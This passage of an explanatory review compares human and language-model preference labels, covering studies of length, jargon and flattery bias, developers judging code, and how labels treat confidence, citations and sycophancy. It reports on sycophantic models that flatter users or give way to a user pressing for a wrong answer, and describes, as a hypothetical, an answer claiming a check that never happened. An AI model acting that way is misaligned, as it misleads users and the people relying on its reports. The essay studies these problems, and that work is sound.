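Many developers replace annotators with language models that act as judges, which works only if the judges apply criteria similar to the annotators'. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to compare the two sets of criteria. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 human-labelled pairs from Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers.

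The models agreed with people on roughly 70% of the pairs. All three models favored answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards answers that stressed flexibility. People were also more likely than the models to prefer answers about personal growth and resilience over answers about emotions and empathy. GPT-5.1 and Claude gave about six percentage points less credit than people did to answers that complied with harmful requests.

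On Reddit posts about academic life, people tended to prefer short, informal replies, while GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones. GPT-5.1 and the Reddit users agreed on only about 30% of pairs from the academic and legal forums, whereas guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.1 and the users may have opposite preferences, but the figure would be the same if the labels were accidentally reversed, so the comparison needs checking.

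Features with clear names also explain only part of the judges' choices. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the autoencoder's features predicted the three models' choices with a score of 0.61 to 0.66. A neural network trained directly on those choices scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most 6 of the 32 features taken from it had a name that fitted. The gap is smaller for human choices. In the study by Movva and colleagues, features scored 0.672 on average, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. A list of criteria found this way will probably be incomplete.

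### Editing one property at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five properties of answers: length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each property, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add it, then rewrote the result to remove it. People compared the two rewrites, so any quirks of GPT-4o's rewriting should have affected both versions.

Each property had 100 pairs, and each pair received three judgements, which could be ties. Crowd workers in the United States and Britain judged four of the properties. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions required technical knowledge. They compared the majority verdicts with the choices of four reward models.

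| Property added | Most people chose the edited answer | Reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% of pairs | 60.1% |
| Structure, such as lists | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Flattery | about 50% | somewhat less often than people |
| Vagueness | much less often than the reward models | about 61% |

Three language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, far more often than people did.

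The result for length seems to conflict with Wu and Aji's earlier finding that crowd workers usually chose a long correct answer over a short correct one. But the short answers in Wu and Aji's study may have left out something useful, whereas GPT-4o was instructed to change only the length. The two studies suggest that people like the extra detail that often comes with length but dislike padding. This is tentative, because the people and prompts were different.

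The results for jargon show why editing an answer can be more informative than measuring a correlation. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the collection used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. When two answers were similar except for jargon added by GPT-4o, most people preferred the one with jargon in only 20.9% of pairs. In ordinary answers, jargon probably accompanies expertise, which people value. Some of the difference may also arise because Skywork combines labels from people with labels from language models, as Wang and colleagues note.

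The edits did not always isolate one feature. In the paper's example of added length, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that mentions "muscular fortification" and jogging for at least 30 minutes a day. The edit added jargon and information as well as words, and people may have reacted to any of these. The researchers also did not check that the answers were correct, so some pairs may contain errors.

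The percentages also overstate how strongly individuals felt, because taking a majority vote makes a mild preference look stronger. If each person independently chose the longer answer 39% of the time, the majority would choose it in about 34% of pairs. The researchers excluded ties and three-way splits, which left 89 pairs for length, and their agreement measure implies that all three people agreed on only about 16% of these pairs. A reward model trained on individual labels would therefore receive a weaker signal against padding than the table suggests.

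A developer can also edit a correct program, for example by deleting its comments, to measure how much a property affects annotators' choice between that program and another correct one. Some annotators compare the original with the other program, and others compare the version without comments with that same program. The effect of the comments is the difference between how often annotators choose the original and how often they choose the edited version.

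### Telling quality from bias

People preferred structured answers in about 90% of pairs, but the structure may not have made those answers better. A style preference is a judgement of quality if the style helps the reader do something, such as find a fact, follow a procedure or notice a mistake. A clear layout often does this. The preference is a bias if annotators wrongly think the style makes an answer more useful, as when extra length looks thorough but adds no content.

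Statistical control can't separate any benefit that formatting brings to readers from annotators' bias toward it. When Arena adjusts its ranking for headings and lists, it removes both. Li and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which properties to adjust for is partly a matter of interpretation.

To tell them apart, a developer has to measure how well people can use the answers. Suppose a model writes correct instructions for resetting a router, and the developer prepares two versions with the same words, a paragraph and a numbered list. One group compares the versions and says which is easier to follow. Each person in a second group gets one version at random and tries to reset a router, while the developer records the time taken and any mistakes.

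If the first group prefers the list and people using the list make fewer mistakes, the preference reflects quality. If people make no fewer mistakes with the list, those who called it easier to follow were wrong, and their preference is a bias. If they had said only that they liked it more, their preference would be a matter of taste. The worst result for training would be that people prefer the list but make more mistakes with it, because training on their labels would then teach the model to give less useful answers.

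The same design works for length. A developer could lengthen an answer by repeating its points, then give readers of each version a short quiz on the content. If annotators prefer the longer version but its readers score no higher, the annotators are probably mistaking length for substance.

These tests need more people than a preference study does. About 200 independent labels give an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference, but it takes about 350 people per version to detect a drop from 40% to 30% in the share who make a mistake. A developer can't test every pair this way, but could test the few properties that most strongly predict the labels.

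A smaller check is to strip the formatting from both answers and have annotators compare them again. If many now choose the other answer, their original labels depended on the formatting. This doesn't show whether the formatting was useful, only whether the question is worth a larger experiment. The results of that experiment would apply only to similar tasks. A numbered list may help someone reset a router, but as Bharadwaj and colleagues point out, some arguments are easier to convey in prose.

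## Testing the labels on working code

Timing people while they reset a router is slow and expensive, but with programs, a computer can do much of the measuring. Tests show whether a program works, and a count of processor instructions shows how much work it does. Researchers can then compare people's labels with these results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion.

### Developers against measurements

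In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 18 software developers compare pairs of Python programs. Two-thirds of the developers had computer science degrees, and nearly all had programmed for more than two years. Three of them judged each pair on correctness, efficiency or security, and their majority vote decided the result.

Each correctness pair contained a human-written solution and a language model's attempt that had failed a test. For efficiency, the researchers ran both programs on a demanding input and counted processor instructions. For security, they had GPT-4o repair programs that a security scanner had flagged, then checked that the scanner no longer flagged the repaired versions.

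| | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 660 | 352 | 207 |
| Developers' score | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |
| No clear preference | 19% | 11% | 74% |
| Right when they chose | 93% | 78% | 87% |
| "Very high" confidence | 31.8% | 11.3% | 19.2% |
| Average time per developer | 6.8 minutes | about 9 minutes | about 9 minutes |

The developers scored only 59.7% on security, where guessing would score 50%, mostly because they often saw no difference between the two programs. They called 73.9% of the 207 pairs equally secure, and the score counts each of those pairs as half right. They chose a program in only about 54 pairs, and the score implies that they chose the safer one in about 47 of them.

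The efficiency labels are worse for training than the security labels. The developers chose the slower program in about 20% of all efficiency pairs, but the less secure program in only about 3% of security pairs. A wrong label trains a reward model to prefer the worse program, which a tie does not. The security labels would also have been worse if the answer scale had ruled out ties, as NVIDIA's did, and forced a choice in nearly three-quarters of the pairs.

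Someone could easily misjudge a program's speed by reading its code. In one pair, the task involves counting characters in a text. One program calls Python's built-in counting function, and the other goes through the text in a handwritten loop. Both do work in proportion to the length of the text, but the built-in function is much faster because it runs as optimised C code, which isn't visible in either program.

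Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been reasonable, since the instruction count applies to a particular input. In another pair, a program that checks a list for duplicates makes wasteful copies but stops as soon as it finds a duplicate. It uses fewer instructions than the other program if a duplicate comes early. A developer who imagined a list without duplicates could sensibly have preferred the other program.

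The efficiency pairs come closest here to pairs in which both answers are correct, because the researchers drew them from a collection of correct solutions. They chose solutions with clearly different speeds, so developers would probably do worse on pairs with smaller speed differences, like those in ordinary training data.

The security pairs are less certain to contain two correct programs. Liu and colleagues scanned the repaired programs again, but they report no tests of whether those programs still worked. One original instruction asked for a SHA-1 hash, an older kind of digital fingerprint, while the repaired program produced the more secure SHA-256. The two programs give different outputs, so both could be correct only under a looser instruction. The researchers had GPT-4o write a looser instruction for each pair so that the wording wouldn't favor either program.

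The language models in the study had different strengths from the developers. The best model on each criterion scored 68.9% on correctness, 81.2% on efficiency and 99.5% on security. The models date from 2024, so the correctness figure is weak evidence about current ones. The security figure may overstate the models' ability, because GPT-4o wrote every secure version and a model could have scored well just by favoring GPT-4o's style.

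The developers' labels were also expensive. Each pair took a total of 23.4 minutes of their time, which would cost about $6.10 at California's minimum wage, and most developers earn far more than that. Counting instructions costs almost nothing once the programs and a suitable input are ready.

### Why confidence gave no warning

The developers also recorded how confident they were, and none reported low confidence on any of the three criteria. They reported very high confidence more often on security than on efficiency, although their security score was 15 points lower.

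One explanation is that people feel doubt when they notice something they can't evaluate. Developers comparing two loops know they haven't timed them, but if they don't know that a certain function is dangerous, they can be quite sure that a program using it is as safe as one that doesn't.

The same ignorance can lead developers to make a confident wrong choice. In one pair of programs that look up a running process, all three developers chose the less secure one. It passes its command through the system's shell, which would also carry out any extra commands that an attacker slipped into the input. The other program avoids this risk by calling the lookup program directly.

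Confidence was still somewhat informative, though. When pairs without a clear preference are left out, the developers were most accurate on correctness, then security, then efficiency, and their confidence followed the same order. Three criteria are too few to establish a pattern, but confidence may reflect how accurate people's choices are and not the differences they overlook.

The tie rate was a better warning. Every security pair contained a difference that the scanner could detect, so a tie rate of 74% meant that the developers were missing most of these differences. A tie rate only shows this if the pairs are already known to differ, so anyone collecting labels can include some pairs with a measured difference.

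### Experts who know what the difference is

People may prefer the slower program even when they know it is slower. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, told annotators how two programs differed and asked which one they would choose in their daily work.

The dataset has 2,944 pairs of Python programs, and the programs in each pair differ mainly in one of four properties. The 73 annotators had a background in software engineering and a degree in computer science. To qualify, they had to correctly identify the difference in all eight test pairs. Three annotators labelled each pair on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B). The scale had no midpoint because the researchers expected people to drift towards a neutral option.

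| Property | What differs between the programs | Pairs | Mean difference between two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenting | Share of lines that are comments | 765 | 1.93 points |
| Modularity | Number of functions and modules per line of code | 706 | 1.81 points |
| Complexity | How fast running time and memory use grow with the input | 1,030 | 1.67 points |
| Readability | A combined score based on features such as line length and number of loops | 442 | 1.49 points |

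These differences are large for a scale that spans only five points. If two people picked ratings at random, with all six equally likely, their ratings would differ by about 1.94 points on average (70/36). By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the experts' ratings on commenting were almost as far apart as random ones.

Random ratings from 0 to 5 are only a rough baseline, however, because real ratings are not spread evenly. To show how much the spread matters, each row of the table below gives a made-up distribution and the average difference between two ratings drawn independently from it.

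| Share of ratings at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Average difference by chance |
|---|---|
| 10%, 15%, 25%, 25%, 15%, 10% (mostly mild) | 1.61 |
| 17% each (even) | 1.94 |
| 25%, 15%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 25% (mostly strong) | 2.21 |

A difference of 1.93 on commenting would show more agreement than chance predicts if most of those ratings were strong, and 1.49 on readability would be only slightly better than chance if most of those ratings were mild. So the order of the four properties doesn't prove that experts agree more about readability than about comments. A fairer baseline would use the ratings experts gave for each property, much as kappa uses the actual frequency of each label.

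Even that baseline would miss a preference that the experts share across all pairs, as kappa did in the earlier example about length, so a developer should also check how often experts chose the more commented or more readable version overall.

### What the disagreement could mean

The experts may well have had settled but different tastes in comments. Each may also have imagined their own workplace, since they had no particular project to think about. In a separate survey of 25 programmers, respondents said that choices about all four properties depend on the company or project.

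They may also have read quickly. In the researchers' pilot study, people could label about 90 pairs an hour, or one every 40 seconds. The developers in the study by Liu and colleagues took nearly 12 times as long. Knowing the difference in advance saves time, but 40 seconds is still not long for reading two programs. Some labels may reflect what a person thinks of comments in general more than the comments in front of them. Having the same experts label some pairs again would have shown whether their preferences were stable, but not whether they had read the code.

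Liu and colleagues also found a lot of disagreement when they asked about overall preference. For each of 309 tasks, they had one language model write eight programs and picked the two whose text differed most. Developers said which program they would use, and could skip the pair if they saw a tie. The final set excluded any pair with conflicting preferences and had only 145 pairs. Some of the other pairs were presumably ties, and some programs may have been wrong, so the drop doesn't reflect differences in taste alone. But it shows how much a benchmark of "human preference" can depend on leaving out pairs people disagree on.

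The complexity pairs are the most revealing, because computer scientists have a standard way to rank programs by complexity. The experts knew which program the dataset described as less complex, but they still often disagreed about which one they preferred. In one pair, both programs find the longest sequence of characters that two texts share. One program's running time grows exponentially, which makes it useless for long texts. One expert still slightly preferred that program because its comments were more precise.

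That label is recorded in the dataset under complexity, but the expert chose the program because of the comments. The expert's answer was valid, since they were asked which program they would choose. But a reward model trained on it as a judgement of efficiency would learn a preference about comments instead.

### How many of these programs were correct

Mokhova and colleagues designed the four properties so that both versions of a program would work. For commenting and modularity, they had the language model CodeGemma-7B rewrite existing programs with more comments or more functions. When they ran the new versions against the originals, about 14% of the outputs didn't match. They reviewed the mismatches by hand, attributed them to random test values and minor formatting differences, and kept all the programs.

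Matching outputs show that the rewrite preserved the program's behavior on the inputs the researchers tried. If the original had a bug, the new version probably has it too. This hardly matters for a study of comments, because a shared bug doesn't favor either version.

The complexity and readability pairs are less certain to contain two correct programs. The researchers took the human-written programs in these pairs from public collections of algorithms. The paper reports no comparison of their outputs, and some of its examples suggest that the outputs would differ. In one task, the program must choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit, and the description requires it to return both the total value and the chosen items. According to GPT-5's explanation of its rating, one program returns both and the other returns only the value, which would make the second program incomplete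 under the task description.

The dataset's description of how two programs differ can also be questionable. In another pair, both programs find the largest number that divides two given numbers. The dataset labels one as more complex, but both GPT-5 and an expert describe it as the simpler program, while the other calculates extra numbers that the task doesn't need. All three experts preferred the program labelled as more complex. A developer who relied on the label would count three votes against efficiency, when the experts had chosen the more efficient program.

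These examples come from a small set in which at least one expert disagreed with GPT-5, so they don't show how common such problems are. But they give reason to trust the commenting and modularity results more than the other two as evidence about correct programs.

The researchers also had five language models rate the same pairs. The models' ratings differed from the experts' average by 1.25 to 1.89 points, while two experts differed from each other by 1.74 on average. These figures don't show that some models agreed with the experts better than the experts agreed among themselves, because an average of three ratings varies less than a single rating. If everyone rated at random, one rating would differ from another by 1.94 points on average, but from the average of three others by only about 1.65.

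GPT-5 used each of the six ratings about as often as the experts did, but its ratings of individual pairs were further from the experts' average than those of most of the other models. A model can therefore match the overall spread of people's ratings without predicting which program they will prefer.

### Style rules as a predictor of votes

Tests miss something that programmers care about. On Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between suggested pieces of code, model rankings correlate weakly or even negatively with scores on popular test-based benchmarks. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *SWE-IF* and propose that the missing factor is how well a model follows instructions about style.

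They collected 30 instructions that software can check, such as keeping lines under 79 characters, limiting the number of branches in a function or writing documentation in a certain format. The checks for 27 of them use Ruff, a linter, which compares code with a list of rules. They then added the instructions to two existing sets of programming problems and had 31 language models solve them.

To see whether this helps explain people's preferences, the researchers gave each model a combined score:

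combined score = α × share of style instructions followed + (1 − α) × share of problems solved

They compared this score with the models' ratings on the coding section of LMArena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, which draws on more than 800,000 votes. They tried values of α from 0, which counts only the tests, to 1, which counts only the style instructions. A mixture of the two always matched the ratings best. On everyday programming problems, the best α was 0.4 with one measure of correlation and 0.7 with another.

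Because α can be 0 or 1, the best combined score always matches the ratings at least as well as either part alone. The evidence for combining them is that the improvement was clear, according to the researchers, and appeared on both sets of problems. The exact value of α is much less certain, because it depends on the measure of correlation and the researchers had ratings for only 30 models.

On everyday programming problems, style instructions alone predicted the models' ranking better than tests alone did, but tests were the better predictor on contest problems, where the hard part is finding a working algorithm.

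These results concern whole models. A model with better training may write more correct programs, follow style instructions more closely and explain its code more clearly, and voters could be rewarding any of these. The voters also compared answers that may have been wrong, and most had probably never asked for lines under 79 characters. The study gives good reason to look beyond tests when predicting which model people will like, but it can't show that people choose the tidier of two correct programs.

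The checks may be more useful than the correlation to someone collecting labels. Once a team has decided on a rule, a linter can check which program follows it, so annotators don't have to. People still have to decide which rules are worth having.

Style changes can also break a working program, just as shortening sometimes broke the proofs described earlier. When Zhong and colleagues gave models five style instructions one after another on the everyday problems, the share of problems solved fell on average by 9.3% of its original value.

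### Letting annotators run the programs

Many differences between working programs are hard to see in the code but obvious when the programs run. For *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a public voting site where people can run programs from two models, click through the results and edit the code before they vote. The site shows both results at the same time so that voters don't favor the faster model. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations in which at least one program had run and the user had made at least two requests.

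They then had two experienced programmers judge 470 of these comparisons again, without seeing the original votes. Both ran all the programs and had up to ten minutes per comparison. The programmers agreed with 80.4% and 86.0% of the original votes, and with each other 83.2% of the time. Voters could choose either program, a tie or "both bad", so these rates are well above chance (kappas between 0.61 and 0.72).

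Some of that agreement was probably easy to reach, since many pairs must have included a program that crashed or did the wrong thing. Zhuo and colleagues explain that in the remaining disagreements, both programs often ran successfully but differed in how they handled inputs, error messages or the steps a user had to follow. A person's preference could depend on what they happened to try. For example, only someone who enters an invalid date will see a helpful error message.

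Two careful people with the same taste can disagree in this way because they tested different parts of the program. A developer can reduce this disagreement by giving everyone the same short list of things to try, but the labels then reflect only what is on the list.

People also tend to test the programs only briefly. In 72% of the 5,557 sessions for which the site recorded clicks and typing, people interacted with the program for 30 seconds or less. That is enough time to compare how two web pages look, but people are unlikely to discover in that time that a program slows down with large amounts of data or leaks a password.

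The study has no group of voters who only read the code, so it doesn't show how much running the code improves people's judgements. The researchers did make this comparison for language models acting as judges. The best model matched 58.7% of the votes when given only the code, and 66.2% when also given the results, such as screenshots and error logs. Most models improved, but one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The gains were largest for diagrams and games, where the result is mostly visual, and smaller for problem-solving tasks.

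### Which properties to measure and which to ask about

Together, these studies suggest that developers should measure the properties a computer can measure and have specialists look for flaws that most programmers lack the knowledge to find. Preference labels are best for judging everything else, and for deciding how much each measured property should count.

| Property | How to judge it | What preference labels can add |
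|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Tests | Reports of errors that the tests missed |
| Speed and memory use | Measurements on realistic inputs | How much speed people would give up for simpler code |
| Rules in a style guide | A linter | Which rules the team should adopt |
| Security | A scanner, then security specialists | Little, if the annotators are general programmers |
| Behaviour on screen | People who run both programs and try the same things | Which behaviour users prefer |
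| Comments and division into functions | The people who will work with the code | The preference itself |

No security specialists took part in the study by Liu and colleagues, so the case for specialists is partly an inference from how rarely ordinary developers saw a difference that the scanner had found. Specialists are also needed because scanners make mistakes, and a program without a warning may still be unsafe.

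Readability doesn't fit neatly into one row. Line length is easy to measure, but teams rarely care about it for its own sake. They usually want code that their members can understand and change without mistakes. If a timed trial of that is too expensive, labels from the people who will maintain the code are a reasonable substitute, as long as the developer treats them as predictions that could be wrong.

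For the two meeting-room programs, the developer could start by timing both on a realistic number of bookings, and perhaps on a hundred times as many. If the dense loop takes 0.02 seconds and the version with small functions takes 0.03, annotators can probably ignore speed. If the times are 2 seconds and 40 seconds, annotators should see those figures before they choose. Their labels would then record whether they think the clearer program is worth the wait, which the developer can't determine by measuring the programs.

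## Testing the labels on honesty

Labels about honesty are harder to check than labels about speed, which a developer can test by timing both programs. Honesty depends on whether an answer fits the information the model had and what it did, which the text alone may not show. One correct answer may express a justified degree of confidence, identify what the model left unchecked, cite sources that support its claims and avoid flattering the reader, while another does none of these things.

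### One fact stated two ways

Suppose a model gives two answers when asked for the capital of Palau. Answer A is "The capital is Ngerulmud. I checked the government's website." Answer B is "I think it's Ngerulmud, but I haven't looked it up." Ngerulmud is the capital, so both answers count as correct. The table shows how the honesty of each answer depends on what the model did before answering.

| What the model did | Answer A | Answer B |
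|---|---|---|
| Opened the website, which named Ngerulmud | Honest | False, because the model did look it up |
| Looked nothing up, but names Ngerulmud almost every time it gets this question | Claims a check that never happened | Truthful about the check, but sounds too unsure |
| Looked nothing up, and names another town about half the time | Claims a check that never happened and hides real doubt | Honest |

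An annotator sees the same two sentences in all three cases. Looking up the capital would show that both answers are correct, but not whether the model had visited the website. Most annotators would probably choose A, which is the right choice in the first case and a bad one in the third.

Confidence is especially hard to judge because a single pair of answers can't show whether a model is calibrated. A calibrated model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Phrases such as "I think" also mean different things to different people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on stated uncertainty, cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance.

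### Assertive wording and unnoticed errors

If annotators can't see how well founded an answer is, they may judge it by how sure it sounds. The best-known test of this is in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which first examines which faults an overall quality score reflects. Crowd workers checked 900 texts, such as summaries and how-to guides, for ten types of error. Other workers rated the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

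The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information from the prompt lowered it much less. Four types of error had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest.

The small weight on factual errors doesn't prove that people care little about facts. The workers who gave the overall scores may not have noticed the errors, since nobody had told them to look for any. The error marks were also less reliable for facts than for refusals, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.64 against 0.94, and unreliable marks make an estimated effect look smaller. Under either explanation, the scores contain little information about factual accuracy, which is a problem for a developer who trains on them.

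In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied how assertive the answers were. They gave language models a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers marked the errors. Because the instruction could also change how many errors the models made, the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The figures below exclude refusals.

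| Style of answer | Crowd workers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers marked errors in about a third as many assertive answers as cautious ones, but the researchers found errors in about twice as many. The researchers checked roughly 60 answers per style, before excluding refusals, so their error rates of 12.5% for cautious answers and 24.6% for assertive ones represent about 6 and 14 errors. Those counts are too small to be confident that the assertive answers had more errors, but they don't support the crowd workers' impression that the assertive answers had fewer.

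Crowd workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took them under three minutes. In that time, they had to read two answers and check each for seven types of error.

Assertive wording could affect the label even when both answers are correct and there are no factual errors for it to hide. An annotator may suspect a cautious answer of an error it doesn't contain, and assertive wording could also improve the general impression an answer makes. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 in this study, but the researchers didn't analyse correct answers separately. The experiment therefore makes a bias between correct answers plausible but doesn't measure it.

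Cautious answers can also deserve their lower scores. One model, asked to explain cautiously how to make sloe gin, wrote that it didn't know much about the subject and described how to make ordinary gin instead. An answer doesn't have to sound assertive to score well. At the same level of rated quality, answers from Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than those from Meta's Llama 2 13B. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, but the crowd workers didn't know which model had written an answer.

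### How labels treat expressions of doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of an answer, with no city named. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means annotators would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

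The pattern is much weaker in the preference data used to train that reward model. Zhou and colleagues counted expressions of confidence and doubt in four of the datasets. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Confident expressions were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Within pairs, plain texts were chosen about 9% more often than hedged ones. Even if this means a lead of nine percentage points, or 54.5% to 45.5%, it corresponds to a score gap of only 0.18.

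The reward model's scores are therefore poor evidence of how strongly annotators dislike hedging. Unfinished answers may be so unlike its training data that the scores mean little. One of the four datasets also has "synthetic" in its name, so some of the labels may not come from people.

A larger problem is that hedged answers are more often wrong. In the same paper, nine language models answered multiple-choice questions and stated how sure they were. Their confident answers were right 53% of the time, but their hedged answers only 32%. An annotator who can't check the facts therefore has good reason to prefer the answer without a hedge. When both answers are correct, this preference no longer helps, and it penalises a model for being open about its doubts. The dataset counts can't show whether annotators would still avoid the hedged answer if they knew both were correct.

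*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested people on 100 answers to factual questions, each prepared in plain, confident and hedged versions that differed only in wording. Nine people, three for each version, judged whether the answers were correct, with the reference answer in front of them. They were right 87.3% of the time for both the plain and confident versions and 87.0% for the hedged version, a difference of one judgement in 300.

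People can evidently recognise a correct answer despite a hedge when they have the reference answer. But the sample is small enough to miss a difference of a few percentage points, and the participants judged whether each answer was correct, not which version they preferred. Someone can accept "I'm not sure, but it's 53" as correct and still prefer "It's 53".

Language models acting as judges were much less reliable on this task, even when given the reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of another model's correct answers when they were stated plainly but only 73.7% when they were hedged. A developer who replaces human annotators with model judges could therefore penalize hedged answers, which the people in this test didn't do. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may do better.

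Evidence also suggests that people value uncertainty in some settings. Wedgwood and colleagues' finding that people lean towards flexibility is one example, although it concerns content more than stated confidence. In the psychological studies that Ulmer and colleagues reviewed, confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in people who hedged was more resilient. Annotators usually label a pair once and never learn whether their trust was justified, so their labels are likely to capture the first impression.

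### When a hedge helps the reader

Zhou and colleagues used a game to test whether hedges are useful. If they are useless, a preference against them is harmless. Participants saw difficult questions about capital cities with answers from an imaginary AI assistant, and chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up later. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking it up. Each condition had 25 participants, who played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well.

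When the assistant sounded confident only if it was right and hedged only if it was wrong, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. The researchers removed the worst-performing fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, which raises that figure, but participants could clearly use the hedges.

In another condition, the assistant gave five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds. Participants made the right decision 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, even though the assistant's wording was reliable again. In a third condition, the assistant instead hedged on five correct answers. Participants' accuracy was lower at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%.

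Needless hedging is therefore a fault too, because it makes people look up answers they could have used. A label against "I think it's Ngerulmud" would be right if the model knows Palau's capital well. In this game, though, misplaced confidence did more lasting damage, and a model can cause it without saying "I'm certain". Participants in a separate task relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openly confident ones, so leaving out a justified hedge can mislead readers as much as claiming too much certainty.

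A developer shouldn't want annotators to favor either hedged or plain answers in general, because the label should depend on what the model had reason to believe. Annotators don't have that information.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations are easier to check than confidence, because readers can open the cited source. On Search Arena, a section of the Chatbot Arena site, people compare answers from models that can search the web and vote for the one they prefer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues analysed about 12,000 of these votes in *Search Arena* (2025) and found that answers with more citations tended to win.

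To find out whether citation quality mattered, the researchers took about 800 conversations and had a language model split each answer into separate claims. Software retrieved the page cited for each claim, and the model judged whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The researchers added the number of citations of each type to the Bradley–Terry formula, much as Arena does with length and formatting. The weight was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an increase in voter preference as supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

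Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Voters also favored longer answers, which have room for more citations, so some of the apparent preference for citations may be a preference for length or, as in the main Chatbot Arena votes, for correctness. Some of the irrelevant citations would have been hard to spot, because the claim differed only slightly from the text of the cited page.

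Voters paid some attention to where information came from. With the number of citations held constant, answers that cited programming sites did slightly better and those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. In one example, the losing answer used Wikipedia for a question about sports news, while the winner used a news outlet with more recent information. People can see the name of a source without opening it, but they have to read the page to learn whether it supports the claim. These results suggest that if two answers stated the same correct facts, ordinary voters would barely favor one with sound citations over one with irrelevant citations.

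### Flattery and agreement

Annotators can usually see flattery in an answer, so the bigger problem is that they may like it. Researchers call a model "sycophantic" if it flatters people or agrees with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, and trusted the model behind them more.

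Some people may knowingly choose a sycophantic AI for reasons other than the quality of its advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. For many of them, this looks like a matter of taste. Their labels are valid evidence of which AI they would like to talk to, but would mislead a developer who wants to train a model to give good advice.

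*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model that differed only in their instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, one strongly sycophantic, and the last had no special instruction. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer on factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instruction 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

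About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or used it for feedback on emails. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The sycophantic versions did no better than the one without instructions, and the quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions. Participants seem to have disliked something about the objective version, possibly its tone, its disagreement or both, more than they enjoyed extra flattery. Each participant used only one version, so the study doesn't show which they would have chosen in a side-by-side comparison.

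People also accept only so much flattery. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) describes a test with answers that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings rose from critical answers to neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell when the answers became sycophantic. But when the topic was a conflict in a personal relationship, ratings of warmth rose again for the most extreme flattery. This fits the earlier result from Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose annotators chose answers with added flattery only about half the time.

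Much of the apparent conflict between these studies may come from differences in the answers that flattery was compared with. Annotators favor flattery more often when the alternative is challenging or critical than when it is friendly but honest. If the honest answer is also blunt, the label may reflect its tone, so a test of whether annotators reward flattery on correct answers should compare two equally polite answers with the same content, only one of which contains undeserved praise.

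### Giving annotators the missing information

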